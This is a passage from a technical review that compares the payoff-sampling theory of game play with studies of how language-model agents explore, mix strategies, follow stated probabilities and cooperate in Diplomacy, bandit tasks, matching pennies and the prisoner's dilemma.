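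*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the board game Diplomacy, which, unlike ALFWorld, has opponents. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. The agent generated up to ten candidate sets of orders, a language model predicted the next board for each, and the agent played the most promising set. When the model also received the other players' orders, more candidates led to larger gains in territory. Without those orders, more candidates barely helped, although the model's predicted gains kept growing.

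Payoff samplers would be similarly disappointed, because they choose the action whose trials went best. In the S(1) equilibrium of Osborne and Rubinstein's first example, a newcomer's winning trial pays about 3.15 on average, but she then earns only about 2.56. (Both figures are new calculations.) Her error comes from good luck against real opponents, whereas the Diplomacy agent's error came largely from poor guesses about what the others would do.

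Virtual experimentation requires those guesses to be right on average. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when it had everyone's orders, but only 21% of the time when it had just the agent's. This gap doesn't show that the guesses are wrong on average, because even a perfectly calibrated guess about six opponents would usually be wrong in some detail. A more significant result is that agents succeeded more often in games simulated by the fine-tuned models than in real ones. When the researchers replayed orders from the simulated games on the real board, those orders did much worse than orders chosen there, so the simulated opponents were probably too easy to beat.

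Ni and colleagues also found an error that resembles the separate draws in payoff sampling. They changed the agent's orders in cases where the change made no difference to the next board. When their two fine-tuned models weren't given the other players' orders, they still predicted a difference 52% and 60% of the time. With those orders, they did so 33% and 29% of the time. The models seem to have predicted different moves by the opponents depending on the agent's orders, even though the opponents could not have known those orders. However, two newer models without fine-tuning, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, made this error about twice as often when given the other players' orders, so different predictions about the opponents can't be the whole explanation.

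Many agents of this type use no randomness in their simulations. Chen and Chen's software always takes the most probable token when it writes a prediction. The planner in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) stores each simulated result and reuses it when the same question comes up. Ten simulations of cooperation would then give the same answer and amount to one trial. If the agent also predicts the same opponent move whichever action it considers, it will always prefer to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, as a player with a single belief would.

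*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) describes an agent built for repeated games that also works from a single belief, scoring its candidate strategies against one hypothesis about the opponent. The score rises with the expected payoff and falls with regret, the amount by which the best reply to the opponent's action would have done better. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both parts of the score favour defecting, which always earns more and never causes regret. Yet the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, restored cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. Either its candidate strategies covered more than one round or the model's written reasoning influenced its choices more than the formula did.

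### Rules for testing only some actions

Economists have already extended payoff sampling to players who don't try everything. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, describe a player who already uses some strategy and occasionally reconsiders it. She selects a test set, which always includes her current strategy, and tries each strategy in the set k times against new opponents. She then adopts the one with the highest total. A test-set rule specifies how she selects the set:

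- **Test-all** includes every strategy, as in S(k).
- **Test-α** includes her current strategy and α − 1 others, chosen at random.
- **Test-two** is test-α with α = 2, so she compares her current strategy with one alternative.
- **Test-q** includes each alternative independently with probability q.

The number of trials can vary from one occasion to another, as long as every strategy in the test set gets the same number.

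Smaller test sets allow worse strategies to survive. Suppose one strategy's highest possible payoff is below another's lowest. Under test-all, nobody would adopt the worse strategy, because the better one would beat it in every test. Under test-two, a player may compare the worse strategy with a third strategy instead and adopt the worse one. But if one strategy strictly dominates all the others and players try each tested strategy often enough, the whole population eventually adopts the dominant strategy.

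Players who test few strategies can still cooperate. *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán, 2022) reports high levels of cooperation in the centipede game under the test-two rule.

Several of Sandholm and colleagues' results hold for any rule that gives every strategy at least some minimum chance of being in the test set. A language-model agent may not meet this condition, because it never tests an action that the model never proposes. Even an action that the model proposes 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing among eight independent draws, and if it does appear, it may still not be among the four most frequent.

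### Two candidates in the prisoner's dilemma

A calculation that is not taken from the literature shows how much the choice of candidates can matter. Suppose a population of agents plays the prisoner's dilemma with Osborne's payoffs, and a share p of them cooperate. Each agent draws two candidate actions independently from the population's current mix, as might happen if agents got their ideas from what others were doing. If both candidates are the same, the agent adopts that action without a trial. If they differ, it tries each once against a new opponent and adopts the better one.

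Both candidates are cooperation with probability p². They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and cooperation then wins with probability p(1 − p), as in S(1). The share of cooperators in the next period is therefore

p² + 2p²(1 − p)².

If every agent tried both actions, as in the full procedure, the next share would be p(1 − p). The table compares the two, starting from 99% cooperation.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
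|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two candidates from the current mix** | 99% | 98% | 87% | 42% | 1.4% |
| **Both actions tried** | 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Full cooperation is a rest point of the candidate procedure, because nobody proposes defecting when everyone cooperates. Under the full procedure, agents would try defecting and find that it gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so full cooperation is not a rest point. Even under the candidate procedure, full cooperation is unstable. When only a few agents defect, their share roughly doubles each period, because an agent has two chances to draw defection as a candidate and defection nearly always wins the comparison. The only other rest point of the candidate procedure is universal defection, which is stable.

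Drawing candidates from current behaviour favours common actions over rare ones. In this example, cooperation lasts for several periods while it is common, but once it becomes rare, it disappears much faster than under the full procedure.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials, k. If cooperation wins a direct comparison with probability w, the share of cooperators, p, changes by p(1 − p)(2w − 1) each period, so cooperation can last only if it wins at least half of the comparisons. A strictly dominated action always wins less than half while both actions are in use, so cooperation dies out for any payoffs and any k. This includes the game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, in which ordinary payoff sampling with two trials supports 28% cooperation.

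Candidates also change the prediction when neither action is dominated. In Osborne and Rubinstein's first example, action *a* wins with probability 1 − p², where p is now the share choosing *a*. That probability is one half when p is about 71%, whereas p is 62% in the S(1) equilibrium. A researcher who observed 71% might conclude that players had tried each action dozens of times, even though they had tried each at most once.

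A language model's candidate actions need not follow what other agents are currently doing, because its habits come mostly from training. Suppose every agent proposes cooperation with a fixed probability h on each draw. In equilibrium, the share p of agents that cooperate satisfies p = h² + 2h(1 − h)p(1 − p). If h is 50%, about 37% of agents cooperate, and if h is 90%, about 83% do. Cooperation doesn't die out, because the model keeps proposing it and sometimes draws no alternative. The result depends mostly on h, which has no counterpart in payoff sampling.

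### Do language models try every option?

An agent that can read the payoff matrix has little need to try actions to learn their payoffs. Bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, show what models do when they can learn only from experience. In an early study described by Gurjar and colleagues, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tried 32 prompt designs, and only one produced reliable exploration. It combined GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results.

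Gurjar and colleagues ran a similar task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in 20 runs of 500 choices each. The table shows how often the model chose the best option, and the number of runs in which it never chose that option in the last 250 choices.

| | Choices of the best option | Runs that never chose it in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature 0 or 0.7** | 10% | 90% |
| **Temperature 1** | 13% | 85% |
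| **Temperature 1.5** | 68% | 0% |
| **DORA Explorer** | 70% | 0% |
| **UCB** | 82% | 1% |

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. At low temperatures, the results look as if two of the 20 runs stuck with the best option from early on and the other 18 abandoned it or never tried it. A temperature of 1.5 fixed most of this problem, although Gurjar and colleagues warn that high temperatures also produce more invalid replies.

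Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found early commitment in larger models too. In their task, a model passes each simple arithmetic question to one of two peers, one of which answers correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt includes how often the model has used each peer and how often each was right, along with a reminder that a peer with few attempts may deserve more. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose the same peer almost every time, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others when the researchers varied the peers' success rates. All three models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

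This result might seem to count against payoff sampling, but a payoff sampler would behave in much the same way. Suppose that an agent asks each peer one question and gives the other 48 to whichever did better, choosing at random after a tie. It settles on the better peer with probability

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%.

The first term is the chance that only the better peer answers correctly, and the second is half the chance of a tie. The agent therefore settles on the worse peer in 45% of runs. Even after asking each peer five questions, it chooses the worse one about 38% of the time. These figures are also new calculations. A researcher testing whether a model follows the procedure would have to check whether it tried both peers equally often before settling on one.

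In a further test, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Qwen ended up relying mainly on the worse peer in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a separate program calculated the UCB scores and gave them to the model. So the model could follow a good rule for exploring, but it didn't adopt one by itself and couldn't reliably do the arithmetic. To follow payoff sampling exactly, a language-model agent might likewise need a program to schedule the trials and add up the payoffs.

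### Unequal trials and old rewards

Models that explore don't necessarily try each option equally often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, had language models play two bandit tasks and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies of the same tasks. One task has two slot machines with fixed average rewards, and each game lasts ten rounds. The paper's online appendix includes some of the models' replies.

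In one reply, a DeepSeek model compared an average reward of 8.5 from two plays of one machine with a single reward of 10 from the other, and chose the second machine. This is the payoff-sampling rule of choosing the best average, but with unequal numbers of trials. In another reply, a Gemini model calculated averages of −7 from two plays of one machine and −5.67 from three plays of the other, then chose the machine with the worse average because it had tried that one less. The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either kind of reasoning is.

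Unequal trials can bias the final choice. If an agent abandons an option after one bad result, it never finds out whether that result was just bad luck. If the first result is misleadingly good, the agent keeps playing the option and discovers its mistake. The agent therefore tends to reject good options whose first result was unlucky. In payoff sampling, each option gets k trials whatever the first result is.

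Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each agent favoured options it knew less about. In the two-machine task, the estimate was about 1.1 for people and slightly negative for the basic models, which answered without writing out any reasoning. For three models that reason at length before answering, it ranged from 1.1 to 3.6. Reasoning therefore made the models explore at least as deliberately as people, but people still lost less reward.

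The other task has four machines whose average rewards drift over 300 rounds. The table shows the total reward that each agent lost by not always choosing the best machine.

| | Basic model | Basic model asked to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 3,599 | 2,473 | 1,804 |
| **Gemini** | 3,686 | 1,504 | 1,551 |
| **DeepSeek** | 3,089 | 1,678 | 1,532 |

People lost 1,509 on average, about the same as the best model results. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models explored less effectively than people, partly because every model appeared to avoid machines it knew less about. The evidence for this avoidance is weak, because the same method gave a strongly negative estimate for UCB, an algorithm that always adds a bonus for uncertainty.

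When rewards drift, recent results should count for more than old ones, but a payoff sampler weights all her trials equally. Zhang and colleagues' analysis can't show how much the models discounted old rewards, because it assumes that every agent updates its estimates in the ideal way for this task. It separately measures how likely an agent is to repeat its last choice regardless of the rewards. People and the basic ChatGPT and Gemini models tended to repeat their choices, while the three reasoning models tended to switch. A payoff sampler would switch only during her trials and then keep the same choice.

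## Language-model choices in games that call for mixing

In games like matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, and payoff sampling predicts precisely how often players will choose each action. When Joshua Foster had six language models play such a game, most of them chose one action almost every time. Their choices responded to their own payoffs in the direction that payoff sampling predicts, but far more strongly than it predicts. When the payoffs favoured neither action, the models mostly took whichever one the prompt listed first.

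### Matching pennies with one larger prize

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. The table shows the prizes, Row's first, as multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. Foster set the multiplier m to 2, 4 or 8.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | m, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects mq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These payoffs are equal when q = 1/m, so in Nash equilibrium Column plays Left 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the time when m is 2, 4 or 8. Row plays Top half the time whatever m is, so choosing Top more often as m rises would be an own-payoff effect.

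Each model played both roles. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It contained no instruction to randomise or to earn as much as possible, and no money was paid. The actions were labelled with neutral letters. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, covering every combination of three letter pairs, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions and two listing orders. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies per version and each commercial model gave 10, with each reply in a fresh conversation.

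When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies at m = 8. That is close to the 96% of human subjects who did so in a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, from which Foster took the game. Some of the resemblance could come from memory of that experiment. At the $100 base prize, the summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row when m was 4 and in 27% when m was 8.

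### What the sampling theories predict

Foster did not test the sampling theories, so their predictions here are new calculations. Let p be the share of Row players who choose Top and q the share of Column players who choose Left, and suppose m is greater than 2. Under S(1), Row's trial of Top pays m with probability q, which is more than Bottom can pay. Otherwise it pays 1, which ties with Bottom if the trial of Bottom meets a Left player, and Row then adopts Top half the time. Row therefore adopts Top with probability q + q(1 − q)/2.

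Column gets 1 or 2 from either action. Left wins outright with probability (1 − p)² and ties with probability 2p(1 − p), so Column adopts it with probability (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which is just 1 − p. In equilibrium, q = 1 − p and p = q + q(1 − q)/2. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p² + 3p − 2 = 0,

so 56% of Row players choose Top and 44% of Column players choose Left. The result is the same for every m above 2 because S(1) depends only on the order of the payoffs.

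Under action sampling with two observations, Row chooses Top after seeing at least one Left, because a sample share of one half is more than 1/m. This gives p = 1 − (1 − q)². Column again chooses Left with probability 1 − p, assuming ties are broken evenly. In equilibrium, p = 1 − p², so Row chooses Top 62% of the time and Column chooses Left 38% of the time, at both m = 4 and m = 8. The table compares Foster's results for models that reasoned with the theories, including versions with larger samples.

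| | Top, m = 4 | Top, m = 8 | Left, m = 4 | Left, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Payoff sampling, k = 1** | 56% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| **Payoff sampling, k = 6** | 58% | 64% | 29% | 16% |
| **Action sampling, two observations** | 62% | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| **Action sampling, seven observations** | 61% | 68% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95% | 19% | 17% |
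| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 98% | 34% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 16% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 97% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 99% | 2% | 2% |

Both kinds of sampling correctly predict that Row chooses Top more than half the time, but the models chose Top much more often than predicted. When m is 8, no value of k can produce an S(k) equilibrium with 95% Top. If 95% of Row players chose Top, then with one trial of each action only 5% of Column players would adopt Left, and only about 7% of new Row players would then adopt Top. With more trials, both shares would be even smaller. The theory's predictions are just as far from the choices of Goeree and Holt's human subjects.

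S(1) does better on one point, the effect of m. It predicts the same play at m = 4 and m = 8, while Nash equilibrium predicts that Column's share of Left will halve. For every model except Luna, the share changed by less than three percentage points. Multiplying all the prizes by ten also had little effect, changing no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. QRE with a fixed λ predicts a large effect. Payoff sampling predicts none, but so does Nash equilibrium, and a model that ignored the dollar amounts would also show none.

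Row's choices would also fit a version of payoff sampling in which the player misjudges how opponents behave. If Row imagines six trials of each action against a Column player who picks each side half the time, Top wins about 94% of the time at m = 4 and 98% at m = 8, which is close to most of the results. But Osborne and Rubinstein require imagined opponents to behave like real ones on average, and only Nemotron chose Left nearly half the time. A player who chose the best response to the same mistaken belief would pick Top every time, which fits the results about as well without assuming any trials.

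### Listing order and shares near one half

When m is 2, neither action has an advantage, and every model that reasoned chose Top in about half of its replies as Row. Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts, and the models almost always chose the first-listed action instead of mixing. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

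A population in which half the players always choose one action and half always choose the other can count as mixing only if an opponent can't tell which kind of player she faces. Foster's prompts list both players' actions in corresponding order, with Left first whenever Top is first. If Nemotron played itself at m = 2, Row would therefore match Column almost every time, even though each player chose each action close to 50% of the time overall.

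Listing order can also create a false match with a theory. When Gemma answered without reasoning, it chose Top 56% of the time at m = 4, exactly as S(1) predicts. But at the $100 base prize, it chose Top in all 240 replies when the prompt listed Top first and in none of the 240 when the prompt listed it second. The letters used to label actions had similar effects on other models' answers without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Researchers should therefore compare a sampling theory with the choices under each version of the prompt as well as with the average.

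Raising the temperature made the immediate answers less predictable, but it also pushed them towards 50% whatever the equilibrium was. When Gemma played Column at m = 8, its share of Left rose from 28% to 32% as the temperature went up, further from the Nash equilibrium share of 12.5%.

### How the models justified their choices

Foster read 68 replies in full, all from games with m equal to 4 or 8. Every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

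As Row, Qwen usually treated Column's two actions as equally likely, which makes Top the better choice. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, so it chose Right. Gemini's replies followed a similar pattern. These replies fit level-k theory, in which a level-1 player responds to an opponent who chooses at random and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player. The choices in the two roles are inconsistent, because Row should choose Bottom if Column always chooses Right, as Gemini did at m = 4 and m = 8.

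In five of Gemma's ten replies as Column and ten of Haiku's twenty, the reason given for choosing Left was instead that it would give the two players higher joint earnings. The payoff-sampling procedure does not include this consideration, although a player who cares about the other's earnings might well use it to break ties.

These explanations count against payoff sampling as a description of how the models decide. In them, the models compare both actions against one belief about the opponent, whereas payoff sampling draws a separate opponent for each action. This evidence is limited because a written explanation may not describe what determined the answer, and because Foster could read only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

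### Following a stated probability

A model could fail to mix because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it can't carry out the right ones. Foster separated these causes with a task without an opponent or prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, such as one third, and the other letter the rest of the time. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

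When the models reasoned first, they almost always picked the more likely letter. Across the eight unequal probabilities, they should have picked the less likely letter about 17% of the time. Gemma and Qwen never picked it in 3,840 replies each, and neither did Haiku or Gemini in 960 each. Luna picked it 6 times in 960 replies, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840.

This matters for virtual experimentation. If an agent always imagines the likelier action and is told that an opponent chooses Left one third of the time, it would imagine Right in every trial and best-respond to Right. Many replies described an imagined draw, including about 65% of Gemma's according to a keyword search, yet Gemma never ended up with the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. However, Foster asked for the model's own choice, not a simulation of someone else's, so the task is only indirect evidence about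 imagined opponents.

In one part of the study, each model was shown its earlier choices as it made ten decisions in a row under the same probabilities. When both letters had a probability of one half, this record brought five of the six models to between 49 and 55%, but it created a different problem, because they got there by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce that split in only about 12.

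At a probability of one third, Gemma picked the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would again produce that count in about 12 sequences. These two models seem to have chosen letters to reach a target count. When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models chose one letter almost every time, even when they could see their previous choices.

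A small new calculation shows that alternation breaks the assumption that a payoff sampler's trials are independent. In the prisoner's dilemma with Osborne's payoffs, suppose opponents cooperate half the time. If a player tries each action once against independent opponents, cooperating looks better 25% of the time. Now suppose she tries cooperating and then defecting against a single opponent who alternates. Half the time, the opponent cooperates first, so she gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Otherwise, the opponent defects first, and she gets 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Cooperating therefore looks better 50% of the time, although the opponent cooperates as often as before.

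### Giving the models a random number generator

In another treatment, Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1. They used one in nearly every decision of the stated-probability task, usually by choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

The tool had less effect in matching pennies, because some models often didn't use it. Haiku drew a number in nearly every game and came close to the Nash frequencies. Gemma drew one in 98% of its decisions when m was 2 but in only 7% when m was 4 or 8, and it kept choosing Top. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had learned the habits of Gemma, Gemini, Nemotron or Qwen could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium.

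With the tool, Luna's results look a little like payoff sampling. It chose Top 58% of the time at both m = 4 and m = 8, while S(6) predicts 58% and 64%. But a blend of two habits could produce similar shares and is a simpler explanation. As Row, Luna drew a number in 77% of these decisions at m = 4 and 80% at m = 8. If it chose Top half the time after drawing and otherwise as often as it did without the tool, the shares would be 61% and 59% (also a new calculation).

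*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had already separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In its game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one unused horse at a time. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is a Nash equilibrium, and before every race a program offered each model a random choice. When the prompt explained that random play was an equilibrium, the stronger of the five models often accepted the offer in games against each other. The weaker models kept to their own plans whatever the prompt said. All five models are now old, but the newer models in Foster's study also differed in their willingness to use outside randomness.

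### Why models repeat the most likely answer

A language model draws its tokens at random, but it can still fail to follow a simple probability because its token probabilities need not match those in the instruction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was using the instruction to pick the likelier answer rather than to sample.

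On some tasks, the top answer scored more than 14 points above the next. With a gap of 14, a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Asking the model to reason through a sampling procedure didn't help, because the procedure needs a random number and the model's random numbers are biased too. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Earlier models had the same weakness. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures up to 1.

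Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it worse at matching requested probabilities. Jang and colleagues compared three instruction-trained models with versions trained only to predict text. About 20% of each text-prediction version's answers would have to change to match the requested probabilities, compared with 34%, 45% and 54% for the instruction-trained models. Further training on other text, mostly computer code, did not have this effect.

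The same models can describe the distributions accurately. When GPT-4o listed the probabilities or wrote out a set of example draws in a single reply, the error was only about 3%. This suggests a way to build an agent that actually uses payoff sampling. The model would state the probability of each of the opponent's actions, and a program would make a separate random draw for every trial. The trials would then be independent, though the predictions would still have to be right on average.

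Asking a model to play a series of different people is less promising. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer the same question 50 times as each respondent. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents also gave a worse estimate of public opinion than asking the model for the whole distribution of answers at once.

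Balanced frequencies can hide predictable play over many rounds as well. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of matching pennies and told the models in the prompt that the equilibrium was 50–50. At temperature zero, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step, so each showed heads exactly half the time and the same copy won every round. Qwen2.5-72B did the same. In 12 other games with only a mixed equilibrium and actions neutrally named Circle and Square, none of the four models they tested came near the equilibrium.

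Action names also affected these models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but only 36 to 52% of the time when the actions were called Circle and Square. Renaming an action doesn't change its payoffs, so neither payoff sampling nor QRE can explain the difference.

### OpenAI models in the Bonn games

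Zhao and colleagues collected choices by language models in the twelve games that Selten and Chmura's students had played in Bonn. Their data set contains 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Every decision was a one-time choice with no history and no information about which model the opponent was.

They measured how far each theory's predictions were from the observed frequencies of the four possible outcomes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome x occurs with frequency f(x) and the theory predicts r(x), the divergence is

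Σ f(x) log(f(x)/r(x)),

which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table shows the average after fitting each theory's parameters separately to every case.

| | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
| **Students against students** | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| **Models against models** | 0.235 | 0.243 |

For scale, predicting that a coin is fair gives a divergence of 0.004 if it lands heads about 54% of the time, and 0.24 if it lands heads about 83% of the time. Both theories therefore describe the students well and the models poorly. Chance variation explains little of the gap. Each pair of models contributed 200 outcomes per game, so if a theory were exactly right, chance would produce an average divergence of less than 0.01.

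However, this comparison is somewhat unfair to the theories. The human figures average over many students, who had 200 rounds to learn, while each of the other figures describes a single pair of models with no experience of the game. The students' first choices would make a better comparison.

Correlated QRE fits the models' choices only 3% better than logit QRE does. There was little correlation for it to capture, since the models answered separately and shared no signal. Any real correlation between their choices would have to come from something like the order of the options in both prompts. Some models did much better in a game that doesn't require mixing. In a three-action game with a single Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, pairs made up of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played the equilibrium 98 to 99% of the time.

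### How to fit the sampling theories

Zhao and colleagues did not fit payoff sampling or action sampling to these choices, but their data would allow it. For each game and each k, a researcher would first compute F(q), the probability that up has the higher total payoff when the column player chooses left with probability q, counting half of any ties. G(p) is the probability that the column player adopts left when the row player chooses up with probability p. The S(k) equilibrium solves p = F(q) and q = G(p). Multiplying the two players' probabilities gives a prediction for each of the four outcomes, and the researcher can score these predictions with the same divergence.

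Predictions for these games should differ enough to distinguish between values of k. In the first Bonn game, for example, S(1) predicts that 38% of row players choose up and 50% of column players choose left, while S(6) predicts 7% and 64%. A single k should apply to all twelve games. A stricter test would estimate k from the six constant-sum games and use it to predict the other six, which differ from them only by added constants.

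No model had information identifying its opponent, so its choices in a given role and game should follow the same distribution against every opponent. Despite the large number of decisions, the data therefore contain only 144 basic frequencies, one for each combination of six models, two roles and twelve games, with 1,400 decisions per frequency. Equilibrium is also a strong assumption for models that have not played each other before. A weaker test would be to put a model's observed share of left into F and check whether the result matches its share of up.

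In Foster's results, for example, Haiku chose Left 16.7% of the time at m = 8. Against such opponents, a new Row player using payoff sampling would adopt Top 24% of the time after trying each action once, or 67% of the time after trying each six times. Haiku chose Top 95% of the time, so payoff sampling doesn't account for its choices with either number of trials, even without assuming equilibrium.

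Any such fit also needs to be compared with that of a simple rival theory. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) studied a game in which models bluffed at 11% to 73% of opportunities, depending on the model. The assumption that each model would keep bluffing at its usual rate predicted new choices at least as well as every version of Nash equilibrium and QRE tested. For the Bonn games, the rival could be a fixed preference for the first-listed option or for a certain label. If payoff sampling predicts choices no better than that, its fit is weak evidence that the models sample payoffs.

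Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to correct their first results. A limit on reply length had cut off some models before they answered, and the software had replaced the missing answers with fixed actions. Such errors can look like strategic behaviour, so researchers should check the raw replies before fitting any theory.

### From single choices to repeated play

Payoff samplers choose after trying the actions, but a model that makes a single choice in a fresh conversation hasn't tried anything. Its choice can show what it expects of an opponent and whether it tends to pick certain labels, but not whether it would choose differently after seeing some payoffs.

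Suppose a population started with Haiku's frequencies at m = 8 and newcomers then actually tried each action once. Most new Row players would find that Bottom paid more, so the share of Top would fall quickly from 95%. This game's S(1) equilibrium is stable under the payoff sampling dynamic, and the population would spiral in towards 56% Top and 44% Left. A population whose first choices look nothing like an S(1) equilibrium could therefore still reach one later if its agents learn in this way.

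One-shot frequencies do not reliably predict play in a repeated match either, because the prompt then contains a history. In Foster's stated-probability task, Gemma usually repeated one letter, but including past choices in the prompt made it alternate. That task had no opponent. In a repeated game, an opponent could notice the alternation and exploit it, and the model might respond in turn.

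## How language-model agents behave over repeated rounds

Over many rounds, a language-model agent sees what its choices earn, so it has at least the information needed for payoff sampling. For the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, S(k) makes three testable predictions. First, roughly a quarter to a half of players cooperate under some combinations of payoffs and number of trials, and nobody cooperates under the others. Second, cooperation depends on l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, but hardly on g, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator. Third, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how many players cooperate.

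Nobody seems to have designed an experiment with language models to check these predictions. In most studies, the same two agents play a whole match and can react to each other, which the basic model leaves out. In the experiment closest to the theory, 18 agents each choose a road.

### GPT-4 and its partners

Akata and colleagues first posted their study in 2023. The version they published in 2025 also covers Claude 2 and Llama 2. It includes 1,224 ten-round matches from six families of two-action games. The prompt told the models how many rounds they would play.

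In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 5. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once, then defected in every remaining round. When the researchers told it in advance what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which gave it a higher total. It started cooperating again only when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

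Grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects, fits both this unforgiving play and GPT-4's play against a partner that always cooperated. Payoff sampling fits only the first match. GPT-4 got 0 there when it cooperated and 10 when it first defected, so a player who tried each action once would also have defected from then on. But a payoff sampler would have tried both actions against the cooperative partner too. GPT-4 cooperated with that partner in all ten rounds and never tried defecting, which would have given it a payoff of 10 instead of 8.

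GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite against a partner that alternated, so they matched in only half of the rounds. A payoff sampler would do no better here. The alternating partner began with GPT-4's favourite, so a sampler in GPT-4's place that tried its favourite first and the other option second would get 10 and then 7, and would stick with its favourite.

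Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own helped here. With human partners, it also led to more joint cooperation, and more of the people believed they were playing a person. The prompt steers the model towards forming one belief about its partner's move and responding to it, which is closer to Nash reasoning or action sampling than to trying actions and comparing their payoffs.

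### Ten rounds with a known end

Newer models differ from one another far more than those early ones suggest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games. Ten of these are cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The share of cooperative choices in those ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

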